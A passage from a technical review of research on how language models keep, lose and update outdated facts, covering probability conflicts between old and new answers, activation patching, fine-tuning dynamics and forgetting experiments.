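The consistent false rule kept slightly more than half of the probability at every size. Outdated facts resemble this rule more than they resemble random errors, because pages that give a mountain's old height all give the same number. The study also included a test closer to ordinary facts, using Wikipedia paragraphs in which every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". The models gave the original paragraph a higher probability in 45.9% to 48.7% of pairs, so training did not filter out the consistent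 substitution either.

When one side was more common, frequency strongly affected the model's preference. With 40% correct solutions and 60% produced by the false rule, the model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs. With 20% correct and 80% false, it preferred the false one in 90%.

Krestnikov originally attributed the preference for correct solutions to compression, because a short rule that covers many problems takes less capacity than a separate error for each one. The two experiments designed to confirm this explanation did not confirm it, and in the revised paper Krestnikov withdrew the claim that longer false rules lose more probability. Predictability fits the results better. In models with 474 million weights, the correct share was 54.9% when the errors were random, but 43.4% when a digit in the problem determined which error appeared. The same pattern held in models with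 up to 3.08 billion weights.

Even there, the correct solution was more probable than the particular error used in training, and lower confidence in the arithmetic could explain part of the fall. Another exception was a false rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in a solution. The 86-million-weight model gave correct solutions 55.6% against it. The evidence comes mostly from synthetic mathematics, but it gives no reason to expect training to remove an old value that many pages repeat in the same form.

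### Whether changeable facts have more spread-out answers

If conflicting pages leave several answers in a model, its probabilities should be more spread out for facts that change than for facts that don't. Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *DYNAMICQA* on three post-trained models with about 7 billion weights each. They took questions from Wikidata, a public database that volunteers edit, and classed facts with no edits as static and those with more than one edit as temporal. They added a third group of disputable facts from contested Wikipedia articles.

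The researchers measured spread with semantic entropy. They sampled ten answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and averaged the negative log-probabilities of the groups. A higher score should indicate more competing answers.

| Semantic entropy without added context | Static facts | Temporal facts | Disputable facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 17.71 | 17.35 | 18.97 |
| Mistral | 11.49 | 11.74 | 12.42 |
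| Qwen2 | 10.43 | 11.09 | 10.40 |

Marjanović and colleagues conclude that models have more internal conflict over changeable facts, but these figures only partly support this. Temporal facts scored higher than static ones in Mistral and Qwen2 but lower in Llama-2. Disputable facts scored higher than static ones in Llama-2 and Mistral but not in Qwen2.

The measure also fits the question poorly. Ten answers can form at most ten groups, and if the groups' probabilities add up to one, their entropy can't exceed ln 10, or about 2.3. The reported scores are far higher because the method doesn't rescale the probabilities, so long or unusual wording also raises the score. The models answered only 7% to 13% of the static and temporal questions correctly without help, so much of the spread may come from guessing. A Wikidata edit can also correct an error rather than record a change in the world.

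The clearer result was that when the prompt included a passage with a different answer, the models adopted that answer for 61% to 78% of static facts but only 45% to 61% of temporal ones. MULAN, another 2024 study, reached conflicting conclusions about changeable facts. *Temporal Fact Conflicts in LLMs* (2026) reran both studies to examine how their datasets and scoring methods contributed to the disagreement.

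To test directly whether a model has kept a particular old answer, researchers have to specify the old and new values and score both. High entropy does not show that the model has kept that answer, and neither does resistance to a new passage.

### Office-holders before and after a handover

In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on 8,746 handovers between 2010 and 2024, using names from Wikidata. The handovers covered five posts: head of state, head of government, chief executive, chairperson and head coach. Each outgoing holder had to have served at least 180 days, and the successor had to take over within about 60 days. The researchers checked these criteria automatically and had not yet completed a planned manual check of 200 records.

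Each record has a plain question and a dated one. For the handover from Nicolas Sarkozy to François Hollande in 2012, the plain question would be "Who is the head of state of France?" and the dated one "As of 2013, who was the head of state of France?" The date always falls within the new holder's term. The researchers scored the old and new holders' names by mean log-probability per token in four open-weight base models.

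They defined parametric temporal conflict as a case that meets two conditions. The model favours the old answer after the plain question, and strongly favours the new one after the dated question:

P(old | q) > P(new | q)

P(new | q, date) ≫ P(old | q, date)

If the new name scores higher than the old one only when the question includes a date, the model must have learned something about the new holder. Hossain and colleagues conclude that in such cases the newer fact is present but "dispreferred", so adding it to the model again would be the wrong remedy. When they counted conflicts, however, they required only that the new name score higher after the dated question, by however small a margin.

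A recovery filter excludes names that the model hardly knew. A record counts only if the new name has a mean log-probability of at least −3 per token after the dated question, or about 5% per token. Long names can pass this filter easily. If a three-token name has a first token with a probability of 0.1% and the other two tokens are certain, its mean is −2.3, so it passes even though the model would begin that name only once in 1,000 samples.

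The filter kept between 28.2% and 66.1% of the records, depending on the model. Conflicts made up 4.1% to 10.3% of the records it kept. The researchers then tried several ways to get the models to answer with the new name in these cases.

| | Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records kept by the filter | 28.2% | 39.8% | 64.6% | 66.1% |
| Conflicts among those records | 4.1% | 7.1% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
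| Conflicts in which the new name won after: | | | | |
| a date before the question | 61.4% | 78.2% | 79.4% | 80.5% |
| an instruction to give the current fact | 41.6% | 27.8% | 15.4% | 19.3% |
| patching at the most effective layer | 72.3% | 85.1% | 82.4% | 81.6% |
| an edit along the learned direction | 51.5% | 61.7% | 29.3% | 38.2% |
| an edit along a random direction | 25.7% | 17.7% | 24.1% | 31.2% |

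The date in the table is a short prefix, such as "In 2013:", added before the plain question. It made the new name win in 61% to 81% of conflicts. But the researchers had chosen these conflicts because a slightly different dated question had already made the new name win, so the prefix's failure in the other 19% to 39% is more surprising.

### Patching and editing hidden states

Hossain and colleagues also looked for where in the network the date changes the answer. A language model consists of a stack of layers. Each layer updates every token's hidden state, which is a list of numbers, and the model computes its logits from the last layer's output.

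Activation patching copies a hidden state from one run of the model into another. The researchers did this as follows:

1. They ran the model on the dated question and saved the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, at one chosen layer.
2. They ran it on the plain question and, at the same layer and position, replaced the hidden state with the saved one.
3. They let the remaining layers finish the computation and scored both names.
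4. They counted how often the new name now won, and repeated the procedure for every layer.

Patching had almost no effect in roughly the first 60% of layers. Its effect then rose steeply to a peak of 72% to 85% of conflicts. The peak was at layer 23 of 28 in both Qwen models and near the end of the other two models. Each model had at least six neighbouring layers with nearly the same effect.

These results show at which layers information from the date has reached the end of the prompt. They are weaker evidence about where a model stores a preference for the old name, because the dated run already favours the new name in every case. A late hidden state contains most of the finished prediction, so copying it tends to copy the answer too. In Llama the peak was at the last layer, where almost no computation remains.

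*Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) also used activation patching to locate conflicting knowledge from training data. Hossain and colleagues describe it as a study of synthetic biographies, whereas their own study covers real changes in who holds an office.

Their other intervention used the average effect of the date on the hidden state. For each conflict, they subtracted the hidden state for the plain question from the one for the dated question. They averaged these differences to get a single direction, then added a multiple of it to the hidden state while the model processed the plain question. If the direction influences which answer the model gives, this edit should flip more answers than an equally large edit in a random direction.

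It did so in all four models, but the gap was 44 percentage points for Qwen-2.5-7B and only 5 for Mistral and 7 for Llama. The paper's summary ranges, 29% to 62% against 18% to 31%, don't show how small the gap was for those two models. On records not used to build the direction, the edit flipped 32% to 54% of conflicts, but it also changed 15% to 22% of answers where there was no conflict.

The direction worked at least as well on those records when the researchers added it near the start of the network, where patching had almost no effect. The experiment is therefore evidence that the direction can influence the answer, but it doesn't locate the preference in a particular layer. Hossain and colleagues make the same distinction. They don't recommend the edit as a fix, because including a date in the prompt works better.

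Correcting outdated answers automatically requires finding the conflicts first. The researchers trained a probe, a small classifier that reads hidden states, to recognise conflicts from the plain question alone, and tested it on offices and organisations that it hadn't seen in training. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a record with a conflict above a record without one, was between 0.47 and 0.66, where 0.5 is guessing. At the main threshold it caught only 3% to 23% of conflicts. Because the probe failed, all the success rates in the table apply to conflicts that the researchers had already identified by scoring both names.

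### Near-ties

The counts of conflicts would be misleading if many were near-ties, in which a small change of wording could make the other name more probable. Over all 8,746 records, the old name was more probable after the plain question in only 53.0% to 54.4% of cases, and many of the posts are too obscure for the models to know much about either holder.

The date raised the new name's mean log-probability by only 0.09 to 0.18 nats (natural-log units) per token, which multiplies the per-token probability by about 1.09 to 1.20. The old name's score may have risen too, so the margin could have changed by less. A few records may also have shifted much more than the average, and the paper doesn't report the distribution of margins, so we can't count the near-ties directly.

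A date in the new holder's term should never make the model switch to the old name, so we can estimate how many answers change for other reasons by counting the switches in that direction. The first three columns below come from the paper, and we calculated the last by subtraction.

| Model | New name wins, plain question | New name wins, dated question | Flips to the new name | Flips to the old name |
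|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 47.0% | 47.5% | 2.4% | 1.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 45.6% | 47.6% | 3.6% | 1.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 46.0% | 49.7% | 6.0% | 2.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0% | 50.5% | 7.3% | 2.8% |

If changes of wording flip near-ties equally often in both directions, they could explain about 80% of the smallest model's conflicts and about 40% of those in the other three models. These figures cover conflicts before the recovery filter, which removed about half of the smallest model's but few of Llama's. The filter tests how probable the new name is, not how far ahead it is, so it wouldn't necessarily remove near-ties. The random edits flipped between 18% and 31% of the filtered conflicts, which also suggests that some of these are near-ties.

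Near-ties probably do not explain all the conflicts, because the conflicts follow a pattern. They are most common for heads of state, whom training text mentions often, reaching 23.5% of head-of-state records in Llama. Llama also has more conflicts than the other models for handovers from 2022 to 2024, which fits its more recent training data.

Different models also share more conflicts than chance predicts. Mistral has 524 conflicts and Llama has 642. Two unrelated sets of those sizes would have about 39 records in common, but these have 193. The two Qwen models share 38, where chance predicts about 8. Both overlaps are about five times what chance predicts, so the difference between them mostly reflects how many conflicts each model has. Hossain and colleagues instead took the larger overlap between Mistral and Llama as a sign that similarly recent training data matters more than belonging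 to the same model family.

### New holders who had already left

The plain question is in the present tense, but many of the "new" holders no longer hold the post. Emmanuel Macron replaced Hollande in 2017, so neither Sarkozy nor Hollande is a correct answer to "Who is the head of state of France?" If a model scored Sarkozy slightly above Hollande, and adding a date to the question reversed that order, the record would count as a conflict even if the model gave Macron the highest probability.

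This probably affects a large part of the benchmark. Its 8,746 records cover 5,451 countries, companies, clubs and other subjects. When one post changes hands several times in a row, every new holder except the last was later replaced. If each subject had only one post, at least 3,295 records, or 38%, would have a new holder who had since left. Some subjects have two posts, such as a club with a coach and a chairperson, which lowers this estimate, but replacements the benchmark doesn't record raise it.

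For those records, the comparison shows how the model ranks two former office-holders when the question is about neither, so it isn't evidence that the model ranks an outdated answer above a current one. Such a record can still be evidence that both facts coexist in the model. If the model gives Hollande the higher probability for 2013 and Sarkozy for 2010, it has connected each man with his own term. The benchmark tests only dates in the new holder's term, so it can't distinguish that knowledge from a general tendency to favour one of the names when a question includes a date.

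The models also rarely wrote either name. When they answered conflict questions freely with greedy decoding, the plain question produced the old holder's name in at most 10% of cases and the new holder's in at most 21%. Many replies named someone else or only defined the post, as in "The head of state of Sri Lanka is the President." When a date preceded the question, the new holder's name appeared in only 1% to 15% of replies, although it scored higher than the old holder's in 61% to 81% of conflicts with the same prefix.

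Base models often continue a question with something other than an answer, so these replies don't refute the scores. But they show that "the old name scores higher than the new one" is a much weaker finding than "the model gives the outdated answer". Adding the current holder to the candidates and reporting the candidates' total probability would show how often a user would actually see the old name as the answer.

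## How the old and new answers' probabilities change during training

The comparisons of office-holders used finished models, so they can't show when or how quickly an old answer lost its lead. Measuring this requires training a model on the new answer and scoring both answers at successive checkpoints. A short calculation predicts how the two probabilities should change in the simplest case, but real training runs differ from this prediction in ways that affect how we interpret the scores.

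### One step toward the new value

Suppose that training can adjust the logit of each possible next token separately. The training text gives the new value, so the loss is

L = −ln p_new = −u_new + ln Σ_j exp(u_j)

The slope of this loss is p_new − 1 for the new value's logit and p_j for the logit of any other token j. Gradient descent, the standard training method, moves each logit against its slope by an amount proportional to a step size η:

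- The new value's logit rises by η(1 − p_new).
- Every other logit falls by η × p_j, in proportion to that token's own probability.

The margin therefore rises by η(1 − p_new + p_old) at each step. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) derives the same update for a network in which only the final layer learns. In that case, η is the learning rate multiplied by the squared length of the hidden state.

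This example uses η = 1 and a model that initially strongly favours the old value, and for simplicity it treats all the remaining answers as one token. In the first step, the old value's logit falls by 0.90, which multiplies its unnormalised share by e^(−0.90), or 0.41. The new value's logit rises by 0.98, which multiplies its share by 2.66. Rescaling the four shares to add up to one gives the second row of the table.

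| Steps | Old value | New value | Third answer | Rest | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.03 | −3.81 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.06 | −1.93 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.07 | −0.30 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.09 | 0.06 | +0.82 |

Under greedy decoding, the output switches to the new value between steps 2 and 3. At that point the old value still has 26% of the probability, so it would appear in about a quarter of replies sampled at temperature 1. Someone who saw only the greedy output would see only this switch, although the probabilities moved at every step.

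The third answer's probability more than doubles before it falls, even though training lowers its logit every time. The old answer's logit falls faster, so some of the old answer's probability shifts to the third answer. An answer can therefore become more probable during training without any support from the training text.

The updates to the old value's logit also shrink during training. The logit falls by 0.90 in the first step, 0.74 in the second and 0.47 in the third, because each fall is proportional to the old value's remaining probability. With only two possible answers and the same step size, an old value that starts at 90% takes about 50 steps to reach 1% and about 450 more to reach 0.1%. In practice, developers mostly train with Adam, which rescales each update by the recent size of the gradients, so the slowdown may be weaker.

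The losing answers also keep their order. If the old value has a higher probability than the third answer, each step shrinks the gap between their logits by η(p_old − p_third). The gap is ln(p_old / p_third), which is always more than 2(p_old − p_third) because the two probabilities can't add up to more than one. The third answer therefore never overtakes the old value at any step size up to 2, though the ratio of the old value's probability to the third answer's falls from 18 to 1 to less than 3 to 1 after three steps.

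In this model, the old value ends up second most probable only because it started as the most probable. Its rank after a correction is therefore no evidence that the network stores it separately.

The new value's lead is also easily lost at first. If the next page after step 3 gives the old value, the same rule with the roles reversed puts the old value back at 54% and the new one at 32% in one step. If the training data keeps mixing both kinds of page, the probabilities settle into the balance between frequencies derived earlier.

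### Weights that many prompts share

A real network has no separate control for each logit. It computes every logit from the same weights, so a step that raises the new value after one prompt also changes the logits after other prompts. Ren and Sutherland split this effect into three factors. If training uses prompt x_u with answer y_u, and we then observe a prompt x_o, the change in the log-probabilities is approximately

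Δ log P(y | x_o) ≈ −η × A(x_o) × K(x_o, x_u) × G(x_u, y_u)

The names of the factors come from *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025). G, the prediction gap, is the model's probabilities after the training prompt minus the target, which is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the rest. It sets the direction and strength of the push. K measures similarity by multiplying the gradients of the logits on the two prompts, and it determines how much of the push reaches the observed prompt. A is normalisation, which converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities while keeping the sum of the probabilities at one.

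The table above shows the special case where K passes the push on unchanged for the training prompt and blocks it for every other prompt. In that case, a correction would never carry over to a paraphrase or damage an unrelated fact. In a trained network, K passes part of the push on to other prompts, so both can happen.

The formula holds for one small step. To apply it to a whole training run, Ren and Sutherland assume that one example's influence on others stays relatively stable. They checked this assumption in small image classifiers and in language models. In an image classifier, training on a handwritten 4 also raised the probability of "4" for images of similar-looking digits, such as 9s.

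They then fine-tuned Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with between 410 million and 2.8 billion weights on 5,000 questions with preferred answers. Every 25 updates they scored several kinds of text after 500 of those questions, including text that the models never saw in training:

- The preferred answer rose throughout.
- Paraphrases of the preferred answer, and a less preferred answer to the same question, rose at first and then fell.
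- Random sequences of English words fell from start to finish.
- Preferred answers to other questions in the training set rose, even when scored after the wrong question.

Ren and Sutherland attribute the rise and fall to two opposing effects. While the prediction gap is large, learning the preferred answer also raises the probability of similar texts. As the gap closes, this effect weakens, and the other texts lose probability because the total is fixed. Ren and Sutherland say the last result may explain one kind of false answer, in which a fine-tuned model replies to one question with material from another.

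Answers that ChatGPT had written strongly influenced one another whatever they were about, presumably because they shared a style, so similarity here doesn't mean similarity of meaning. An old value's log-probability could therefore rise early in fine-tuning on the new value, because the sentences stating the two values usually differ only in a number or a name.

### Training against an answer

The training described so far only raises the new value's probability. Some methods also lower the probability of an unwanted answer, which reverses the signs in the same algebra. The penalised token's logit falls by η(1 − p), where p is that token's probability, and every other logit rises in proportion to its own probability. The table shows the result of one step that penalises the old value, with η = 1, in two situations.

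| | Old value | New value | Third answer | Rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old value in the lead, before | 90% | 2% | 5% | 3% |
| Old value in the lead, after | 88.7% | 2.2% | 5.7% | 3.4% |
| New value in the lead, before | 2% | 90% | 5% | 3% |
| New value in the lead, after | 0.3% | 96.1% | 2.3% | 1.3% |

When the old value is the most probable answer, the first training step barely affects it, but the push against it grows as its probability falls. Most of the probability it loses goes to the third answer, which started out more probable than the new value and increases its lead with every step. A developer who only penalised the old value would replace it with the model's next most probable answer, which might be just as wrong.

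When the new value is already the most probable answer, penalising the old one cuts the third answer's probability by more than half, even though training doesn't act on the third answer directly. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. For a single softmax over fixed hidden states, they prove that the penalised answer's probability always falls and that the most probable of the other answers always becomes more probable. Most of the rest tend to lose probability too, especially when one answer is far more probable than the others and the penalised one was already improbable. If the third answer is another wording of the new value, such as "1611" for "1,611", it loses probability along with the errors.

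The effect matters most for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way of training on pairs of replies. DPO raises the probability of a preferred reply relative to a rejected one, but often both become less probable. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) cites several earlier analyses that found this. In Ren and Sutherland's DPO runs, almost every reply they tracked lost probability. To find where it had gone, they scored the most probable token at each position of the preferred reply. The total log-probability of those tokens rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes through the data. Training on the preferred replies alone had raised the log-probability of those replies only from −130 to −90.

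Their remedy was to train the model on the rejected replies as well as the preferred ones before DPO, so that DPO would penalize text that was no longer improbable. The resulting model beat an ordinarily trained one in 47% of comparisons before DPO, whether ChatGPT or Claude was the judge. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take images as well as text, also traces squeezing to rejected answers that were already easy to rule out. It attributes the problem to an unregulated penalty rather than to preference training as such.

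Squeezing may matter less for a simple correction. If the preferred and rejected answers follow the same text and differ at one token, the upward and downward pushes on the other tokens cancel. In the free-logit model, training the model to prefer "611" over "622" after "1," would raise the logit for "611", lower the logit for "622" by the same amount and leave the rest unchanged. In longer answers, the pushes no longer cancel this way once the texts diverge, because the model then predicts the later tokens from different contexts. A drop in the old value's probability after DPO is therefore weak evidence that the new value has replaced it, unless the new value's log-probability has held steady or risen.

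### Facts that fade without a replacement

A fact can also lose probability because the training text stops mentioning it. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, measured this by adding invented facts to the pretraining of OLMo, an open model with published checkpoints and training data. They resumed training from checkpoints of the 1-billion-weight and 7-billion-weight models. Every 100 steps, they replaced part of a batch with a passage about something fictional, such as a government of Mars.

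For each passage, they scored a short target phrase in three kinds of unfinished sentence: sentences copied from the passage, paraphrases of those sentences, and sentences that required combining several from the passage. There were 1,800 test sentences in all. Some models saw the same passage ten times, some saw ten paraphrases of it, and others saw it once.

After each exposure, the phrase's log-probability jumped and then fell until the next exposure. The jump was largest for the copied sentence and smallest for the one that combined information. Repeating an identical passage produced bigger jumps than paraphrasing it, but the gains faded faster, and by step 2,000 the two methods had reached about the same level. The model therefore learned a fact in pretraining through many small gains, each partly lost before the next.

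To measure the loss, Chang and colleagues define retainability as the share of the total gain that survives t steps after the last peak:

R(t) = (log P at t − log P before) / (log P at the peak − log P before)

If a phrase's log probability is −8 just before the model first sees the fact, peaks at −5 and later stands at −7, the model has kept a third of the gain. The decline followed a power law in the number of training steps, fast at first and then more slowly. Larger batches slowed the forgetting, and duplicated data sped it up. The 7-billion-weight model gained more per exposure than the smaller one, but checkpoints from later in pretraining gained no more than earlier ones.

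The probabilities of these invented facts fell even though the facts had no competing values. An old value's probability could fall in the same way, and a researcher who tracked only that probability might attribute the drop to a correction that the model had hardly learned.

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, observed a more abrupt loss. They trained small models, most with 44 million weights, on biographies of invented people, each with six attributes such as a birthplace, a university and an employer. They tested the models on sentence templates that hadn't appeared in that person's training biographies, so the models couldn't score well by remembering a sentence.

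An ideal model that has learned how common each attribute value is, but nothing about individuals, has a loss equal to the entropy of the attribute values. This baseline matters for interpreting small probabilities. If 5% of the people in the data attended one university, a model that gives that university a 5% probability for a particular person has not shown that it has learned anything about that person.

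The models learned in three phases. First, they quickly learned the overall frequencies and reached the baseline. They then stayed there for a period that grew almost in proportion to the number of people. Finally, they learned which values belonged to whom. During the plateau, the models were developing the attention patterns (links between positions in the text) that let them retrieve a person's details from the name. When Zucchet and colleagues gave a new model attention patterns from a trained one, the plateau disappeared. A model's score can therefore stay the same while the network changes in ways that make later learning possible.

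Once the models had learned individual facts, they began to give confident but wrong values for people they had never encountered. When the models were fine-tuned on such new people, their accuracy on the original people collapsed within the first few hundred steps, while they had still learned very little about the new ones. They did learn about the new people with more training. Mixing biographies of the original people into the fine-tuning data helped restore the lost facts but didn't prevent the initial drop.

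The attention patterns stayed stable during the collapse, and a much simpler network without attention reproduced the main results. Zucchet and colleagues therefore attribute the damage mainly to the feed-forward layers, which store the associations between names and attributes. The new biographies did not contradict the old ones, so an old value can lose probability without being corrected, because training on other facts disturbed the weights that stored it.

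### How to track two values through training

To separate a correction from these other causes, the researcher needs to choose the questions before training starts and use teacher forcing to score the same old and new values on the same prompts at every checkpoint. The researcher should record each value's log-probability as well as the margin, because a margin that rises from −3 to 0 can mean that the new value became more likely, that the old one became less likely, or that both fell and the old one fell further.

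Some of the prompts should use wordings that don't occur in the training data. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, repeating a passage raised the probability of the copied sentence more than that of its paraphrase, so measuring the margin between the new and old answers only on the training sentence overstates how far the correction has spread. Paraphrases also reveal cases where the old answer is still more probable than the new one in some wordings after falling below it in others.

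Three controls help isolate the correction's effect. Facts that the training doesn't target show how much it damages knowledge in general. An equally plausible value that was never correct shows how much of a rise in an answer's probability comes from shared wording. A second copy of the model, trained for the same number of steps on the same material without the correction, gives an estimate of how far the old value's probability would have fallen anyway.

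The faster the probabilities change, the more often checkpoints need to be saved. OLMo's optimiser carries part of each gradient into later steps, so a phrase's probability peaked some steps after the model saw the passage. Chang and colleagues looked for the peak within 50 steps, by which time only about 0.5% of the original gradient's contribution remained. Checkpoints 1,000 steps apart could have missed the rise and most of the decline that followed. In fine-tuning, the whole change may take a few dozen steps, so the first checkpoints need to be close together.

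The crossover point is where the margin changes sign. If it is m_1 (negative) at step t_1 and m_2 (positive) at step t_2, a straight line between them crosses zero at

t = t_1 + (t_2 − t_1) × |m_1| / (|m_1| + m_2)

For steps 2 and 3 of the numerical example, the formula gives a crossover at step 2.26. With checkpoints only at steps 0 and 3, the estimate would be 2.47. The formula assumes a smooth path, but real margins can cross zero more than once, so it is often more honest to report the interval between the two checkpoints. It is also better to find the crossover for each prompt separately and report the distribution, since the average margin can turn positive while the old value is still more probable on many prompts.

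Once the new answer becomes more probable than the old one, it may not remain so. One check is whether it is still more probable at every later checkpoint of the same run. A harder check is to continue training on text that doesn't mention the fact, because the gains in Chang and colleagues' experiments faded during such training.

### Corrections to a small scene memory

Ren and Wu (2026) combined several of these checks in *Can an Agent Rethink What It Knows?* (Zhekai Ren, the first author, is not the Yi Ren who worked with Sutherland.) They were motivated by machines that have to update facts about a factory or warehouse, but their experiment used only text. Each synthetic scene had four facts (a drink, a fruit, a colour and a type of music), each with four possible values.

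The researchers stored these facts in Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a post-trained model with 4 billion weights. They left its original weights fixed and trained small added matrices in two of its layers, a technique called LoRA. After a first fit of 400 updates, the memories went through different preparations:

- In the "interleaved" condition, training repeatedly changed one fact and changed it back, moving on to a different fact each time.
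- In the "blocked" condition, training made the same changes but completed all those to one fact before starting on the next.
- In the "Constant32" condition, training repeated the initial facts for as many updates as the changes took in the other two.

All three ended with the same short series of changes, so they had the same current facts. Each also had 1,152 preparation updates in total. Four reference conditions had shorter preparations. One, "short", used only the final series of changes, for 128 updates. The other three, called "refit", trained directly on the current facts for 32, 128 or 512 updates.

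The correction then gave one fact a value not in its history and left the other three unchanged. Training cycled through all four current facts, so the model had trained on the new value twice after eight updates and eight times after 32. Ren and Wu tested the model at 0, 4, 8, 16, 24 and 32 updates with three wordings not used in training, and counted an answer only if the whole sentence matched. Each condition had 192 cases, from 16 prepared configurations, four choices of fact to change and three wordings.

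| Preparation | Old value given, 8 updates | New value given, 8 updates | Unchanged facts correct, 8 updates (of 576) | All four facts correct, 8 updates | All four facts correct, 32 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interleaved | 174 | 12 | 566 | 12 | 182 |
| Blocked | 166 | 14 | 546 | 12 | 175 |
| Constant32 | 60 | 117 | 545 | 103 | 164 |
| Short | 52 | 117 | 525 | 102 | 162 |
| Refit, 32 updates | 66 | 104 | 524 | 83 | 149 |
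| Refit, 128 updates | 70 | 105 | 535 | 89 | 151 |
| Refit, 512 updates | 61 | 117 | 545 | 102 | 151 |

After eight updates, the interleaved and blocked memories gave the old value for the changed fact in all but 6 and 12 of 192 cases each. They still got almost all the unchanged facts right, so the failures came from the old value persisting and not from general damage. After 32 updates, they never gave the old value, and they gave the new one in 190 and 188 cases.

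Ren and Wu summed the log-probabilities of all the tokens in each answer, including the one that ends it, and the margin is the new answer's total minus the old one's. After eight updates, the median margin was −2.88 in the interleaved condition and −2.63 in the blocked one, so the old answer was typically about 18 times as probable as the new one with interleaving and 14 times with blocking. For Constant32, the median was already +1.37, so the new answer was typically about 4 times as probable as the old one.

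Constant32 had started further behind, with a median margin of −11.37 before the correction, against −9.60 for the interleaved condition. The old answer's relative advantage was therefore about six times as large in Constant32. Yet its median rose by 12.7 in eight updates, while the interleaved median rose by 6.7. If the logits moved freely, both margins would rise by almost the same amount per update as long as the old value held nearly all the probability, and Constant32 would cross zero later. The reversal must therefore come from how the earlier training had shaped the weights, which the starting margin doesn't capture.

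Changing facts and then changing them back seems to make the next correction slower, but the experiment doesn't establish why. In all five conditions without these repeated changes, the model gave the new value in more than half of the cases after eight updates. The amount of preparation can't explain the difference, because Constant32 and the interleaved condition had equal numbers of updates.

The conditions that crossed over later also ended with all four facts right more often. At 32 updates, the interleaved memory had all four right in 182 cases and the blocked memory in 175, compared with 164 for Constant32.

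In a planned test of whether the order of the changes mattered, Ren and Wu found no difference at eight updates, with 12 complete successes in each condition. However, the comparison narrowly failed their requirement that the two memories' accuracy on current facts differ by at most 5 percentage points before the correction. The interleaved memory answered 99.0% of these questions correctly and the blocked one 93.8%. Half of the blocked memory's 12 errors were only a wrong pronoun in an otherwise correct sentence.

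For stability, the researchers recorded the first checkpoint from which all four facts stayed correct at every later one.

| First stably correct at | Interleaved | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 8 updates | 12 | 12 |
| 16 updates | 138 | 129 |
| 24 updates | 30 | 30 |
| 32 updates | 2 | 4 |
| Not by 32 updates | 10 | 17 |

Most corrections took hold between 8 and 16 updates. At 16 updates, 153 interleaved and 144 blocked cases were fully correct, and three in each condition later became wrong again. Success at 32 updates counts as stable only because there was no later checkpoint. The researchers kept training on the corrected facts throughout, so these figures don't show whether the model would keep the new value when trained on other material.

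The 192 cases are not fully independent, because they come from only four sets of facts and the three wordings of a question test the same trained memory. Small sets of invented preferences may also be easier to overwrite than a fact repeated on thousands of web pages. No old answers appeared after 32 updates, but this does not show how much probability the old values kept or whether a little retraining would bring them back.

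## What is left after an answer disappears from the output

An old answer can disappear from a model's replies, as it did from Ren and Wu's scene memories, because training removed every trace of it, because the usual question no longer brings it up, or because another answer has become slightly more probable. The replies look the same in each case, so a researcher can tell the cases apart only by measuring the old answer's probability, rewording the question or retraining the model for a few steps.

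### Erased, not reached or outranked

An old answer is erased if nothing in the weights favours it over comparable wrong answers. It is stored but not reached if the weights still link it to its subject and the usual prompt doesn't activate that link. It is outranked if the prompt raises its probability but raises another answer's more.

| | Log-probability after the usual prompt | Other prompts | Brief retraining |
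|---|---|---|---|
| Erased | No higher than a comparable wrong value's | No prompt brings it back | Takes as long as learning an unfamiliar value |
| Stored but not reached | Low, possibly as low as a wrong value's | Some prompts bring it back | Faster than learning an unfamiliar value |
| Outranked | Clearly above a wrong value's, but below the leader's | A small change of context can put it first | A few steps can put it first |

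In GPT-4o, the old height of Mount Bartle Frere was outranked but still far more probable than any other wrong height, and adding one sentence could make it the most probable answer. A value with a very low log-probability is harder to classify, because a single prompt can't show whether the value was erased or the prompt just failed to elicit it.

There is evidence that changing the prompt or retraining the model can bring back lost answers. *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which abilities lost in fine-tuning returned when the prompt looked less like the fine-tuning data, or even when it ended in a meaningless suffix. Zheng and colleagues (2025) found that brief training on a few old examples could undo some forgetting, and they named the effect "spurious forgetting". *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*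 (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) uses the term whenever a model seems to lose knowledge in fine-tuning but still stores it.

### Twenty invented facts, one after another

O'Neill and colleagues looked in a model's log-probabilities for traces of answers it had stopped giving. They trained Qwen3-4B on twenty invented facts, one at a time. A typical fact was that Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. For each fact, they trained a new LoRA adapter and merged it into the weights before starting on the next, so each later fact was added to a model that the earlier ones had already changed.

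The model was tested with questions that didn't appear in training, such as how to make solid Zorvathine liquid. The original model answered about 4% of them correctly, and 91% when the prompt stated the fact.

The researchers compared two kinds of training text. One repeated a single sentence in two fixed formats, and the other used 24 examples that reworded the fact, asked about it, applied it or contrasted it with common knowledge. After training on the twentieth fact, the model correctly answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen with repeated statements and 46% with varied examples.

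In a further experiment, the researchers separated the effect of training on a fact from the effect of later training on other facts. They trained the model on one fact and then on ten others, and varied the training text at each stage.

| Correct answers about the original fact | Ten later facts: repeated statements | Ten later facts: varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Original fact: repeated statements | 9.0% | 47.8% |
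| Original fact: varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

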